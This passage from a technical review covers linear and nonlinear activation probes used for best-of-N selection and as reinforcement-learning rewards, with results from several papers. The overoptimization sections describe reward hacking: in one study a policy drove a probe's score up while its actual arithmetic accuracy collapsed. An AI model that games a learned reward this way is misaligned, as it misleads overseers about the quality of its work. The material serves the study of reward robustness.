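A smaller β gives the scores more weight. In the limit as β approaches zero, the procedure always returns the highest-scoring reply, which is best-of-N selection with N = k.

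Let p₀(a) be the model's own probability of writing reply a. Li and colleagues prove that as k grows, the probability of returning a approaches

p(a) = p₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(Q/β) over the model's replies. For finite k, the probability is the expected value of

(share of samples equal to a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / (average of exp(Q/β) over the samples)

With many samples, the share approaches p₀(a) and the average approaches Z.

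The limit is also the solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy π with the highest expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For any π,

E_π[Q] − β·KL(π‖p₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The divergence KL(π‖p) is never negative and is zero only when π = p, so p is the best policy. The proof works for any score, linear or not.

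For example, suppose a model writes a good reply 10% of the time and a poor one otherwise, with scores of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5. The procedure returns the good reply 10% of the time with one sample, 17% with two and 35% with ten, approaching 45% as the number of samples grows.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it is correct. Code-LLaMA-7B solved 29% of the test problems with a single sample. Choosing from 48 samples with the best linear probe raised this to 46%, compared with 34% for a fine-tuned reward model. The training loss made a large difference. The best probe learned by comparing solutions to the same problem, as probes trained on preference pairs do. Probes that learned to predict each program's result separately reached only 38% to 40%, and did slightly worse as k increased. Much of their capacity went to predicting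 which problems were hard, which doesn't help in choosing between solutions to the same problem.

A linear probe trained on about 40,000 human preference pairs from three public datasets was used to pick the best of 48 replies from a LLaMA-7B model. GPT-4 then compared each chosen reply with the one people had preferred in the dataset. DPO (direct preference optimization) and KTO instead fine-tune the whole model on preference data.

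| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9% |
| DPO | 45.0% |
| Linear probe, best of 48 | 50.1% |
| KTO | 51.5% |
| KTO, then linear probe, best of 48 | 55.0% |
| Perfect selection from 48 | 91.6% |

The linear probe improved behaviour about as much as fine-tuning did, and it added to the gain from KTO. It achieved about 23% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring, although perfect selection also benefits from any mistakes GPT-4 makes in a reply's favour. Most of the improvement came from the first five or so samples.

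### Linear and nonlinear probes as selectors

In the same preference experiment, Li and colleagues also tried two- and three-layer neural networks as probes, training on 5% to 100% of 200,336 pairs. The linear probe reached its best win rate with about 20% of the data. The larger probes had lower win rates, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. This seems to be the only published comparison of linear and nonlinear probes that uses human preferences and measures the quality of the selected replies.

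The *Q-Probe* result is weak evidence against nonlinearity itself. Li and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data and don't mention tuning the larger probes separately. Kirin tuned a small network, and it beat the linear probe on held-out pairs. The *Q-Probe* result may therefore show only that larger probes need more careful training.

A second comparison used programs written by GPT-3.5 and took the activations from a separate embedding model. The researchers trained the probes on problems from the MBPP collection, then tested them on new MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a collection with a slightly different format.

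| Training loss | MBPP: linear | MBPP: three layers | HumanEval: linear | HumanEval: three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 65% | 67% | 54% | 53% |
| Cross-entropy | 65% | 67% | 54% | 47% |
| Policy gradient | 66% | 68% | 54% | 51% |

Without selection, GPT-3.5 solved 65% of the MBPP problems and 54% of the HumanEval problems. The three-layer probes scored two percentage points higher than the linear ones on MBPP, the familiar collection, but one to seven points lower on HumanEval, the new one, where they did worse than no selection. This is what one would expect if flexible probes make larger errors away from their training data. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a three-point gap is about five problems.

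Learned pooling also seems to help selection when the target is correctness. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* computes a linear score rₜ and a gate gₜ between 0 and 1 from each token's activations. The reward is Σgₜrₜ / Σgₜ. This model is nonlinear, like other forms of learned pooling, although the paper calls it linear. It has 270,000 parameters, and using it to choose among 64 samples raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems to 62.6%, from 47.2% with one sample. The best of seven much larger reward models reached 53.4%. Training on Llama-3.1-8B's own solutions gave the small model an advantage, but one of the seven had also trained on such solutions and reached only 50.2%. The researchers report that adding the gate can improve performance.

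### Similar benchmark scores, different choices

A probe's score on a preference benchmark can be a poor guide to how well it selects among replies. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives detailed evidence of this from a linear head on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text. The head averages activations over the reply's tokens and has 2,048 weights on the smallest model.

The researchers trained the head without human preference labels. They took captions of web images and made worse copies automatically, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one. Other edits reordered sentences, attached the end of another caption or substituted the caption of another image. The head learned to score each original above the altered copies, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers used labelled preferences only to choose which layer to read.

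On the four-billion-parameter model, moving from the last layer to one six layers below it raised accuracy on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench by 5.8 points, from 57.5% to 63.3%. The researchers had used this benchmark to choose the layer, which may exaggerate the gain. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the same move added 2.1 points. Most changes to the training procedure made little difference. The head on the largest model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

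The choice of training edits had an effect that did not show in the overall score. The researchers sorted the edits by how much each lowered the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image. They then trained one head on the edits with the smallest drops and another on those with the largest.

| Test | One head | Other head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, main categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
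| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two heads are nearly tied on the first benchmark, but one leads by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations and the other leads by about as much on reasoning. This can happen because penalised weights are a weighted sum of the differences in the training pairs, so different edits produce different weight directions. Two directions can order one benchmark's pairs almost equally well and still rank other replies differently.

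The researchers next used the heads to pick the best of 16 captions, and measured how often the chosen captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Heads trained on edited captions did no better than having the model write one caption by always choosing the most probable next word. Yet these heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Recognising a small error in an otherwise identical text is evidently easier than finding the most accurate of 16 different captions.

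The heads were more useful on difficult questions about images. When an eight-billion-parameter model generated the answers, the most common answer was correct 66.8% of the time, while the head from the two-billion-parameter model picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time. But choosing the answer to which the two-billion-parameter model assigned the highest probability reached 76.0% without any training. The head from the eight-billion-parameter model reached 74.0%, although it had the higher VL-RewardBench score.

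Training on the model's own mistakes improved caption selection. The researchers used automatic checks to label candidate outputs as right or wrong, then retrained the two-billion-parameter head on 3,462 right-wrong pairs. The share of selected captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for captions generated by always choosing the most probable word (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). On captions held out of training, it was 4.1 points lower. The same kind of check supplied the labels and measured the result, so this doesn't establish that the captions were more accurate in other ways.

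The retrained head's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The detailed results are mixed, although according to the abstract the head scored lower on every reward benchmark. On the reasoning part of another benchmark, it scored 53.9%, compared with 53.3% for the old head. With the four-billion-parameter backbone, a head that started from the old weights gained a point on VL-RewardBench, so better selection doesn't have to reduce benchmark accuracy.

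A head can fail badly if its training pairs differ in the wrong respect. The researchers trained one variant to prefer human captions to the model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance, and picked captions with more hallucinations than random selection did. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help in choosing among captions that a model wrote.

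The researchers also fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own outputs. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when the linear head picked the pairs, and to 41.2% when the pairs were chosen at random. They conclude that the head's contribution to training is still unproven.

### Probes as rewards for factuality

Reinforcement learning with probe rewards has worked at a larger scale when the target was factual accuracy. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct errors in its own long answers.

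1. One probe locates individual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model writes a correction or withdraws the claim.
3. A further probe scores the result, with separate probes for corrections and withdrawals.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The original model also checks that they are readable and specific.

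None of these probes is linear. The one that locates claims is a small four-layer transformer, and the others use learned pooling. Prasad and colleagues call their probe designs "extremely low-expressivity", but two of the correction probe's matrices alone contain about 7.9 million weights at Gemma's width of 3,840. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, not from people's preferences. The experiment is therefore evidence that probes can serve as rewards, but it did not test linear probes or probes for human preference.

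The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original on new prompts when it ran together with the probes and chose the best of 32 corrections. This total has three parts:

- 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves.

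The original model, with the same probes but no reinforcement learning, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so training and best-of-32 selection together account for a little under half of the headline figure.

As Prasad and colleagues increased the number of candidate corrections to 256, the responses chosen by the reward probes properly handled a growing share of hallucinations. The final share was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own corrections in words. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less.

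Better factual accuracy didn't make the answers clearly more appealing overall. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Gemini also helped produce the training labels and the hallucination counts, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up in these results.

The main practical advantage of the probes was their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search as the reward. They cost about $3,800 with probes.

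### Whether a linear reward can grow without limit

A general argument against optimising a linear reward is that w·h has no maximum over all possible activation vectors. Adding t·w to h raises the reward by t‖w‖², however large t is. An optimiser that could set the activations directly would push them far outside the range of the training data, where the score no longer tracks what people like.

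The argument applies to many nonlinear probes too. A full quadratic has no maximum unless it curves downwards in every direction. A ReLU network's output becomes linear far enough along any ray, and usually rises without limit along some rays. Decision trees have a maximum because they have finitely many leaf values, but the highest-scoring leaf may not contain the best replies.

The usual reply is that a policy produces text, not arbitrary activations. If the probe is applied to a frozen copy of the backbone, its inputs are limited to vectors that some text produces. There are finitely many texts up to any given length, so the reward has a maximum over them. Many language models also rescale their final hidden state to a fixed norm. At width 4,096 that norm is 64, ignoring learned scaling factors, so a linear probe with weight vector w can't give the rescaled state a reward above 64‖w‖.

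For this reason, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Their company, Goodfire, explains in *Features as Rewards* that the policy could then raise its score only through the text it wrote. After training, the probes selected corrections equally well using the trained model's own activations.

Even with a frozen copy, which guarantees a maximum, the highest-scoring text may still be bad. In the earlier example about answer length, a linear probe trained only on comparisons between 100 and 200 words would give the 400-word answer the highest score, although people like it least. This can happen even when the activations are not extreme.

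### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean optimizing a learned reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. Best-of-N partly limits the damage because it can only return one of the N samples, so no reply can become more than N times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning doesn't limit how much more likely a reply can become.

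Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains something the probe greatly overrates, so it scores 10 while all others score 0. Best-of-16 returns such a reply 1.6% of the time, and best-of-256 does so 23% of the time. The KL-penalised optimum from *Q-Probe* with β = 1 returns one 96% of the time, since these replies have a total weight of 0.001·exp(10), or about 22, compared with about 1 for all the others combined. A larger β would reduce this share but would also weaken the effect of differences that the probe scores correctly.

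The scaling study compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence from the starting model, using a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. As divergence grew, reinforcement learning both improved and reduced true quality more slowly than best-of-N did. Adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve true quality. The study used ordinary reward models rather than probes on a frozen backbone.

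A linear probe can fail in the same way. In the student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted one to predict whether a model with half a billion parameters had solved an arithmetic puzzle. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, and using it to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when it was the only reward in reinforcement learning, its average score rose steadily from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The model still wrote in the style of a correct solution, but its arithmetic was more often wrong. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer prevented the collapse.

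This failure and the success of Prasad and colleagues don't show that nonlinear probes are safer rewards, because the two experiments also differ in model size, task, amount of training data and additional checks on the output. During training, Yeung and Ramaswamy also refreshed the copy of the model that the probe read, so that copy's activations could change too.

### Errors away from the training data

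Flexible probes may be more vulnerable to optimization because limited data determine less of their behaviour. Prasad and colleagues make this argument about highly expressive reward models. The argument applies the coverage condition to optimization, since a policy optimized for high rewards will tend to produce replies unlike those people judged.

The possible errors of a linear probe have a simple form. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N when the true reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding. In this setting, the learned reward is correct along those directions and wrong only along the others. A reply can then be selected because it has a large component in an unfamiliar direction, but a large component there also indicates that the reward may be wrong. The paper's remedy is pessimism, as in Zhu and colleagues' penalty on poorly covered replies. A neural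 network has no equally simple formula for such a penalty, because its error can change abruptly between nearby points.

A linear probe can still be wrong, however simple it is. Where people prefer answers of about 200 words, its score may keep rising as answers get longer, or as they get shorter. The direction of such a trend can be arbitrary. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the head's score had a correlation with reply length of −0.57 on the two-billion-parameter backbone and +0.44 on the eight-billion-parameter one, despite the same kinds of training edits. Training a policy against the head on the smaller backbone would encourage shorter replies, while using the larger one would encourage longer replies.

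Nobody seems to have trained one policy against a linear reward probe and another against a nonlinear one using the same backbone and human preferences. The probes in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* estimate the expected reward rather than supply the reward itself. Training against a probe can make it a less reliable measure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple linear probes were less robust to this than an attention probe in early experiments, though the two also pooled tokens differently. A direct test would need people to judge the replies at several stages of training, because the probe's score can rise even if the replies don't improve.
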